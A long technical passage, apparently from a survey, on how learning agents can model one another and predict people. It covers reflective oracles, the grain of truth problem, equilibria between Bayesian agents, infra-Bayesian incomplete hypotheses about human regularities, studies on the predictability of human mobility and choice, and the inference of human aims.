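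Larger sets fail too. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player considers every policy that a computer program can carry out, and the first player's own policy is a program that tosses no coins. The second player could then run this program to predict the first player's next choice, and choose the other side. This counter-policy wins every round, yet it is also a program, so it is among the first player's hypotheses. A player who learned to predict every program would soon start beating it, so such a player's own policy can't be a program that tosses no coins.

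The same argument applies to the second player, so each player faces a policy to which it gave probability zero, just as AIXI does when it meets another AIXI. We could add the first player's policy to the second player's hypotheses, but this changes the second player's best response, which may then fall outside the first player's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how such repairs can become circular. To avoid this, we need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself.

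### What a grain of truth would give

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players learn to play an approximate equilibrium if each has a grain of truth and acts optimally given its beliefs. The theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which all players see every past action and know their own payoffs. For any ε above zero, play eventually comes within ε of the play in some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

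The proof first shows that the players' predictions become accurate, as a single Bayesian agent's do under realizability. Each player then responds optimally to a nearly correct forecast. But the forecast is accurate only for events that happen, so a player may stay wrong about how the others would react to something it never does. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by showing that, in repeated games of this kind, there is always an ε-Nash equilibrium that produces nearly the same play.

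In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability one half. The theorem is surprising here because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as randomising. A Bayesian also has no reason to start at an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock, paper, scissors player who has noticed that her opponent usually chooses rock, and so will choose paper rather than a random option.

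### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that in games like matching pennies, no set of policies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every policy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic policy that only ever makes choices to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
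- Each player has a nearly best response in the set.

To see the conflict, suppose the set contains the first player's nearly best response. It then also contains a deterministic version of that response, and a policy that always chooses the opposite side from that version. If the second player uses this opposite policy, the first player learns to predict it and should match it almost every time. But the first player still makes the deterministic version's choices with at least the fixed probability, and those choices always lose, so it keeps losing a fixed share of rounds it could have won.

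Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. They added small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the players' payoffs. A rational player randomises only if its options have exactly equal value, and after this change the probability of an exact tie is zero. The players in matching pennies therefore don't randomise. They can't both learn to predict each other, because each would then exploit the other's next choice, and only one of them can win.

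### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, the idealised device also used to improve the bounds for Solomonoff induction. The oracle only answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

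This freedom lets the oracle handle programs that defy predictions, like Leike's machine from earlier. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 0.7, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it says yes 30% of the time, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7, and at that threshold the oracle may randomise.

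The oracle also has some freedom when a program may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may answer as if the probability of a 1 were any number from 0.3 to 0.5. This turns every program into a hypothesis whose probabilities add up to 1.

It isn't obvious that one device can answer all such questions consistently, because its answers determine how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. An oracle is consistent if its answers are correct for the behaviour they produce. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such an oracle exists, but their proof gave no way to find one.

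Leike and colleagues then found a search whose answers converge. At stage k, it considers tables that give the probability of a yes to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each program for k steps and rejects any table that the results contradict. If a table survives, the search extends it to the next question with finer rounding. If no extension survives, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many tables, and a consistent oracle exists, so the search eventually makes only ever smaller refinements to its answer to any given question.

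This makes the oracle limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right values, though nobody can tell when a guess has become good enough. No program can compute the oracle outright. If one could, a program could calculate the odds of the oracle's answer about itself, instead of asking for a random answer, and then reliably do the opposite. Even the approximation is far from practical, because the number of possible tables grows from 729 for three questions to about 10³⁰ for ten.

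### Best responses that stay inside

With the oracle, we can define the class of policies that Section 1 mentioned as the exception among hypothesis classes. This class contains every policy that a program can carry out using random bits and the oracle, and there is a matching class of environments. A weighted mixture of all these environments can be completed to another environment in that class, so a player's overall forecast is one of the player's own hypotheses.

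The best response to any environment in the class is also in the class. As with AIXI, the difficulty is telling whether two actions have exactly the same value. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, heads is worth 0.8 and tails 0.6. The player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so the player chooses heads. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle might answer either way, but either choice would be optimal. Leike concludes that a Bayesian agent with these hypotheses has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

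Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class lacks the deterministic policies that his third condition requires. Consider a policy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. All deterministic policies in the class appear on the list, so this policy acts differently from each of them in at least one round.

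Wyeth and colleagues argue that Foster and Young's argument fails for two reasons. The class is countable, so it can't include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. Also, the oracle's answers about programs that never stop are not fixed, and they can be set to make two options exactly equal in value. A player who is indifferent between heads and tails has no reason of its own to choose each half the time. The shared oracle supplies the right odds, so the players reach an equilibrium largely because of the oracle.

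### Games with unknown rules

Kalai and Lehrer assume that the players know the game. When players don't, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that there is another player. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always choosing heads, and the second could raise its share from one third to two thirds by always choosing tails. Neither tries anything else, because both have the kind of prior that keeps AIXI on a poor policy by making hell seem likely if it deviates.

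Thompson sampling avoids this by exploring more. In this version, the player randomly draws a hypothesis about its environment and follows the best policy for it for a while before drawing again. How long it waits depends on how much it discounts later rewards. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, half of the remaining discounted reward lies within the next 69 steps and 90% within the next 230. Over time, the player has to cover a growing share of that remaining reward before it draws again.

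Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players in any computable game use Thompson sampling over the oracle's class of environments, then for any ε above zero, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The players don't have to know the game's rules or how many other players there are.

The guarantee doesn't cover what players would do in situations that never arise. It also compares each policy only with the best that is still possible given what has happened so far. In the heaven-and-hell example, a player that has already gone to hell counts as playing a best response, because nothing it does matters anymore.

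Wyeth and colleagues complete the 2016 solution. The earlier paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with a reflective oracle, but it didn't construct the policy class or prove this. Wyeth and colleagues construct a single mixture policy that, for each policy in the class, gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under that policy. If each player uses this mixture to forecast every other player, the theorem's conditions hold, and Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an equilibrium without extra exploration. The players also don't have to know that the others are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary. The new proofs allow more than two actions and different actions for different players.

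### Agents that predict their own actions

The same methods apply to an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own future actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. As it learns to predict these improved choices, it includes them in its estimates, so it can improve further without searching through long plans.

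For this to work, the agent's hypotheses about itself must include its own policy. Catt and colleagues hadn't constructed a class of hypotheses that meets this requirement, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class does. They don't prove that Self-AIXI always ends up acting optimally, because that also requires a technical condition on how it behaves after actions it wouldn't normally take.

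*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts the agent and its environment into a single hypothesis, which it calls a universe. Each universe assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates on both, so its own action can be evidence about what others will do.

Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent, with the payoffs above. It gives these probabilities to four universes:

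| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other does too is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the agent therefore cooperates. An ordinary Bayesian player would not treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, and would give the other a 50% chance of cooperating either way. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

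The paper measures how closely a prior ties the agent to its environment by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its two parts. In the table, each agent cooperates with probability 0.5, so the universe where both cooperate would have probability 0.25 if there were no tie. Its actual probability is 0.4, so the similarity is the base-2 logarithm of 0.4/0.25, or about 0.68 bits. Under a prior with no such ties, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

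### What is proved about cooperation

The paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including what its actions reveal about others, and these beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are also optimal given the true similarities between the agents. The paper proves that in repeated games, agents with a grain of truth approach subjective embedded equilibria and, under further conditions, embedded equilibria. If the agents see only part of what happens, the first result holds in a weaker form, in which the agents' private histories can be correlated.

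These theorems show that cooperation can be stable, but not that it will occur. Suppose an agent has seen a long run of mutual cooperation. It assigns 99% probability to a universe where the run continues forever and 1% to one where both agents defect from now on. If it considers defecting, only the second universe is consistent with that action, so it expects a payoff of 1 instead of 2. It keeps cooperating, and so never tests its belief that the other agent would defect at the same moment. Agents whose priors don't link their own actions to the other agent's can settle on permanent defection instead.

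The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. The paper proves that favouring short programs always links the agent to its environment to some degree, because a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, while two copies take only a little over 1,000. But the link can be too weak for cooperation, which in the example requires a 75% chance that the other agent makes the same choice. The agents also use evidential reasoning, so with a suitable prior they would pay in XOR blackmail.

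These agents have their own grain of truth problem, because their hypotheses must include the actual universe, which contains their own behaviour. The obvious extension of AIXI described in Section 1 predicts actions and observations together, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* showed that its behaviour falls outside its hypotheses and that it fails to learn some sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the problem in two ways. One extends reflective oracles. The other uses a reflective universal inductor, a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor, and the paper proves that such a predictor exists. The paper's results about cooperation are theorems about idealised agents, and it doesn't show that they hold for agents anyone could build.

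### The price of keeping complete models

Reflective oracles let agents of equal power model one another completely, but no physical agent has such an oracle. A real agent would have to stop searching for the oracle at some point and act on its current guess. It would then be an ordinary program, and a faster opponent that could also predict its random bits could run it and beat it at matching pennies.

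The theory also covers every opponent that an ordinary program can describe, but players who use a reflective oracle must normally all use the same one. Many such oracles exist, and a policy that relies on one may be impossible to compute with another. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

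Incomplete hypotheses require much less. An agent can guarantee itself roughly the minimax value of a game without modeling its opponent, and some algorithms with such guarantees take little computation. But the guaranteed payoff can be low. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most an agent can guarantee itself against an arbitrary opponent is a payoff of 1 per round, by always defecting.

A narrower hypothesis can raise the payoff the agent can guarantee. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that the other player cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round. This doesn't specify the other player's first move or its response to defection, but if it is true, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 in every round after the first. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn to always cooperate without knowing how the other player works or whether that player uses an oracle.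 Complete models don't guarantee a better result, since permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium of this game.

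## How can an agent predict people it cannot simulate?

Nobody has a reflective oracle, and no agent of ordinary size can run a copy of someone's brain. Kosoy conjectures in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* that there might be a middle stage, where a learning algorithm has enough computing power for a human mind to be realizable but the world at large is still far too complex. The algorithm could then learn to imitate a person, and so gain some of that person's ability to cope with the rest of the world. Kosoy adds that emulating a whole brain would still take a formidable amount of computation, though a rougher imitation might be good enough. An agent with less computing power can still use regularities in people's behaviour without modelling their minds.

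### Statistical, goal-directed and computational regularities

A statistical regularity is something a person usually does. For example, a clerk may open her office door to couriers on nearly every weekday. As an incomplete hypothesis, this is the credal set of all distributions over histories that satisfy

P(she opens | history so far) ≥ 0.95 on every weekday

The condition applies whatever has happened before, and the hypothesis does not constrain weekends or anything else. Knowing only that she opens on 95% of weekdays in the long run would be much less useful, because if a courier came on one weekday in 20, Murphy could make her ignore the bell on exactly those days.

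A goal-directed regularity is a tendency to act well by some aim, within limits. Let u(a) be the value of option a to the person. The hypothesis is then

P(u(her choice) ≥ highest u − ε | history so far) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the amount of value she may give up without noticing, and δ is the chance that she makes a larger mistake. Suppose the clerk loses 2 units of value by walking to the door and 10 by missing a parcel, because she then has to fetch it from a depot. Opening is better by 8, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 she opens with probability at least 0.95. If she lost only 2.5 by missing a parcel, the two options would differ by 0.5, which is less than ε, so either choice would be consistent with the hypothesis.

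A computational regularity is a match between a person's choices and the output of a program:

P(her choice = the program's output | history so far) ≥ 1 − δ

The program might be a rota that sets who works on which day, or a chess engine that looks four moves ahead and often picks the same move as a certain club player. The agent can adopt the hypothesis before running the program, as the ferry captain could with her tide program. If the program is too slow, the agent may be able to find a faster one that gives the same answers, as in the earlier chess example.

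Each condition defines a closed convex set. Multiplying both sides by the probability of the history gives a linear inequality, and any mixture of two distributions that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it. The three formulas are only examples of what an incomplete hypothesis can express.

### A courier and a clerk

Suppose a courier has one parcel a day for the clerk. Delivering it in person earns a reward of 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and leaving it in a locker earns 0.6. The courier assumes that the clerk opens with probability at least 0.95 on each weekday, and assumes nothing about weekends.

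On a weekday, going to the door guarantees an average of 0.95, which is better than the locker. At the weekend, Murphy can keep the door shut, so the courier uses the locker. His guaranteed average is

(5 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.6) / 7 = 0.85 a day

If he could simulate the clerk perfectly, he would also use the locker on the weekdays when she was not going to open. If the chance of her opening on a weekday were exactly 0.95, that would raise his weekday average from 0.95 to 0.98. A simulation would help much more at the weekend if the clerk were often in, because he would know when to go to the door.

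Now suppose he learns that the clerk works on one weekend day each week, that she then opens with probability at least 0.9, and that a rota program determines which day it is. As with the two levers, this knowledge doesn't raise his guarantee until he runs the program. Going to the door on both days may earn him only 0.9 for the weekend, compared with 1.2 from using the locker twice. Once the program has named the day, he can go to the door on that day and use the locker on the other:

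(5 × 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 7 ≈ 0.89 a day

Running the program is therefore worth 0.3 a week to him. He still doesn't know why the clerk opens the door or what she does on her day off.

He doesn't need precise numbers either. Going to the door is better than using the locker whenever the clerk opens with a probability above 0.6, so a hypothesis that guaranteed only 0.7 would lead to the same weekday choices. But he can't prove even 0.7 from past deliveries, because they don't show that her chance of opening will stay the same. If it never changes, and she has opened 100 times out of 100, he can be 95% confident that it is at least 0.97.

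The example shows how useful such hypotheses are once the courier has them. Aryal and colleagues' program chose only between simulated slot machines, so it provides no evidence about whether an infra-Bayesian learner would find hypotheses like these in data about real people.

### How regular are people's movements?

The best-known estimate comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010), which used three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Whenever someone used their phone, the record showed the nearest tower, which located them within about 3 square kilometres. For a typical user, about 70% of hours had no record, so Song and colleagues had to extrapolate. They checked their method on 100 people with complete hourly records and excluded the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

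They then calculated the entropy of each user's hourly locations. If a typical user had moved at random among their usual places, each hour would have brought 6 bits of new information, as much as a choice among 64 places. The order and timing of visits reduced this to about 0.8 bits, as much as a choice among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places.

A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into an upper limit on accuracy. For a person with entropy S who visits N places, no method can predict the next location correctly more often than Π, where

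S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the first two terms add up to 0.37 and the last is 0.42, for a total close to the measured 0.8 bits. Song and colleagues found that the limit was near 93% for most users, including those who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

The 93% is the accuracy that a perfect method might reach, but an agent that wants a guarantee needs a lower bound. The same work provides a rough one. Guessing that a user was at the place they visited most often at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 90% at night and was lowest around lunchtime and in the early evening. These are averages over many people, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular person on a particular day.

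Much of the regularity also comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed location data from the phones of 604 people, most of them students at a Danish university. With hourly predictions and areas of about the same size, the ceiling on accuracy was 95.5%, but predicting that a person would not move was right 88.3% of the time. When they removed the time people spent in one place and considered only where they would go next, the ceiling fell to 71.1%. Picking the place the person most often visited after the current one was right 39.8% of the time. People who chose among more places were harder to predict, but the distance they travelled made no difference.

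Other estimates vary with the data and the method. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) cites a re-estimate of 88% and warns that phone records approximate movement rather roughly. According to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016), the ceiling is 81–85% when the calculation accounts for which places a person can reach. It was still 85% for the population of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Visits to new places were much harder to predict, with accuracy of at most 41%.

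Such ceilings can help an agent decide where to use its computing power. Xu, Bi and colleagues point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) that a better method is worth looking for when current accuracy is far below the ceiling, and hardly worth the effort when it is close. In the Danish data, the simple method's accuracy of 39.8% was far below the ceiling of 71.1%, so an agent that needed to know where people would go next had good reason to try a better method.

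### Predicting choices in experiments

Habits are less useful for predicting what people will do when they face an unfamiliar choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to predict choices in psychological experiments. They trained Llama, an existing language model with 70 billion parameters, on text versions of 160 experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted a small set of additional ones to improve predictions of the participants' choices, but not of the rest of the text.

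Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Converting these averages back into probabilities gives a typical probability for the choice that people made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
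| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The familiar task with a new story was a treasure hunt in which magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the training data. The training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning, so Centaur's advantage over Llama in such experiments is the best evidence that it learned something general, although it still predicted people's responses in them poorly. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur take part in experiments by feeding its own choices back into it. In a task that tests how people explore, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

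Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways. Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. When they removed everything except the participants' choices, it did better on two. Centaur's predictions were best with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their previous response.

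The order to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants had read the real instructions and the text showed that they didn't always choose J. A good predictor of their behaviour should therefore ignore the order. The success with choices alone is stronger evidence, because it shows how much can be predicted from simple patterns in a sequence. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside commentator who thinks that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the broader programme. Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's results on experiments that were new to it.

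Other critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports the complaint that Centaur remembers too many digits and reacts faster than any person could. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to someone who reads about an experiment and guesses how the story continues. The paper grants that such models may predict some behaviour more and more accurately, provided the relevant patterns are preserved in text.

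An agent that only needs predictions can accept most of these criticisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses a task in which some people repeat whatever has just paid off and others think ahead about where each choice leads. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of these styles, although it has no explicit mechanism for thinking ahead. For a courier, the right mixture would be enough. A mechanism becomes important when conditions change, because a cue that worked in the old data may stop working. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combine neural networks with explicit psychological models in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, an approach that could help with this problem. They also question the usual assumption that a few running summaries of past rewards drive people's choices.

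An agent could use Centaur as the program in a computational hypothesis, for example that a person's true chance of making each choice is within 10 percentage points of Centaur's forecast. The published averages don't establish this. A typical probability of 64% could arise if Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 95% half the time and 43% the other half. A safer hypothesis would cover only confident forecasts. It might say that whenever Centaur gives an option at least 95%, the person chooses it with a probability of at least 85%. The agent would treat all other choices as unknown.

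### When people react to being predicted

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on what policy they expect. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms could come to expect the higher prices and build them into wages, and the extra jobs would then disappear. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

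The courier can run into the same problem. Suppose the clerk opened on weekdays because a missed parcel meant a trip to the depot. After he starts using the locker at weekends, she realises that any parcel she misses will end up in the locker within a few days, so she opens on only half of weekdays. If the courier keeps to his plan, he earns (5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6)/7, or about 0.53 a day, which is less than the 0.6 he would get from the locker alone.

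His hypothesis required her to open with probability at least 0.95 whatever had happened before, so it was false from the start, even though every delivery before the change agreed with it. The theory now guarantees him only what his true hypotheses support, such as that the locker always yields 0.6. He would soon have good reason to drop the false hypothesis, because under it three failures on three successive weekdays have a probability of at most 1 in 8,000.

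A law can prevent this failure by making the clerk's behaviour depend on the courier's policy. Suppose the courier assumes that the clerk opens with probability at least 0.95 on weekdays if his policy never uses the locker, and that she may do anything otherwise. Going to the door every day then guarantees 5 × 0.95/7, or about 0.68 a day. Always using the locker guarantees 0.6, and using it only at weekends guarantees 0.17, so the courier goes to the door every day. His guarantee is lower than the original 0.85, but it no longer depends on the clerk keeping her habit when he changes his.

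A goal-directed hypothesis can do better because it includes the reason for the habit. Suppose fetching a late parcel from the locker lowers the clerk's utility by 1.5, while opening the door still lowers it by 2. The options now differ by only 0.5, so with ε = 1 the hypothesis no longer implies that she will open the door. The courier could have worked this out before he first used the locker. Many economists responded to Lucas similarly, by building models from people's aims and constraints instead of past correlations alone.

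If an agent learns that a hypothesis is false only by falling into a trap, it drops the hypothesis too late. A driver who has seen thousands of pedestrians wait at a red light may rely on this until one steps in front of her car. An incomplete hypothesis protects her from whatever it leaves open, but not from any false claim it makes about what pedestrians will do.

### Inferring what people want

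A goal-directed hypothesis is only as good as its account of how people pursue their aims. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people have bounded rationality, which means that they decide with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. They may therefore settle for an option that is good enough. A common mathematical model assumes instead that people choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes:

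P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / (sum of exp(β u(b)) over all options b)

The number β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost always chooses the best option. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski use a richer model, which treats apparently irrational behaviour as the rational choice of someone with limited mental capacities and biased beliefs.

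The choice of model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a man eats at a nearby café on nine days out of ten and walks to a noodle shop on the other. The longer walk lowers his utility by 2. If β is 1, his choices imply that the noodle shop is worse overall by ln 9, or about 2.2, so he likes its food slightly less than the café's. If β is 2, it is worse overall by only 1.1, so he likes its food more, by 0.9. Both conclusions could be wrong, because he might believe that the noodle shop is usually closed at lunchtime. He might like its food more by 5, in which case he would gain 3 each time he ate there instead of at the café.

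Inverse reinforcement learning infers aims from behaviour. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study which errors in the assumed model of behaviour do harm. They group aims into classes that are equivalent for a given purpose, for example because they lead to the same policy. An error is harmless if the inferred aim is in the same class as the true one. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be harmless under each of the standard models.

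People's beliefs can also distort the feedback they give to a machine. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments in which people's internal models influenced their feedback when they compared two options, when they corrected a machine's movements and when they could switch it off. For example, someone who wrongly expects a delivery robot to skid may stop it on a safe road. A learner that ignores this belief might conclude that the person doesn't want the delivery.

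There is a deeper difficulty, which is that any behaviour is perfectly rational for some aim. The man at the café may simply want to eat wherever he in fact eats. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on such grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. Kosoy disagrees. She proposes to look for an aim that is much simpler than the behaviour it explains, and to score each candidate roughly as follows:

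Score = length of the shortest program that does at least as well by this aim − length of the shortest description of the aim

Suppose the aim of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well as a certain player takes 50,000 bits. The score is the difference, 49,000. The aim of making exactly this player's moves takes about as many bits to describe as a program that makes them, so its score is close to zero.

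As with interactivity, no program can compute this score in general. Kosoy also conjectured that the aim of an ideal agent is essentially unique. The precise statement turned out to be false, but she thinks a corrected version may hold. She hopes to use such a theory to design an AI that infers a user's aims and pursues them more capably than the user could, though this proposal is still informal.

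An incomplete hypothesis can describe the man's behaviour without specifying what he wants. "He goes to the café with probability at least 0.85" is true under all three explanations, as long as nobody tells him about the noodle shop's opening hours. This is enough for the café's owner, who only has to decide how much soup to make.

Someone who wants to help the man also needs to know which explanation is right. Suppose telling him the opening hours causes 0.1 units of bother and brings him 3 units of benefit if he has the false belief. An agent that puts all the explanations into one unweighted union stays silent, because in the worst case the news is useless. One that instead weights the explanations tells him if it gives the false belief more than about 3%. His reaction may also show which explanation was right.
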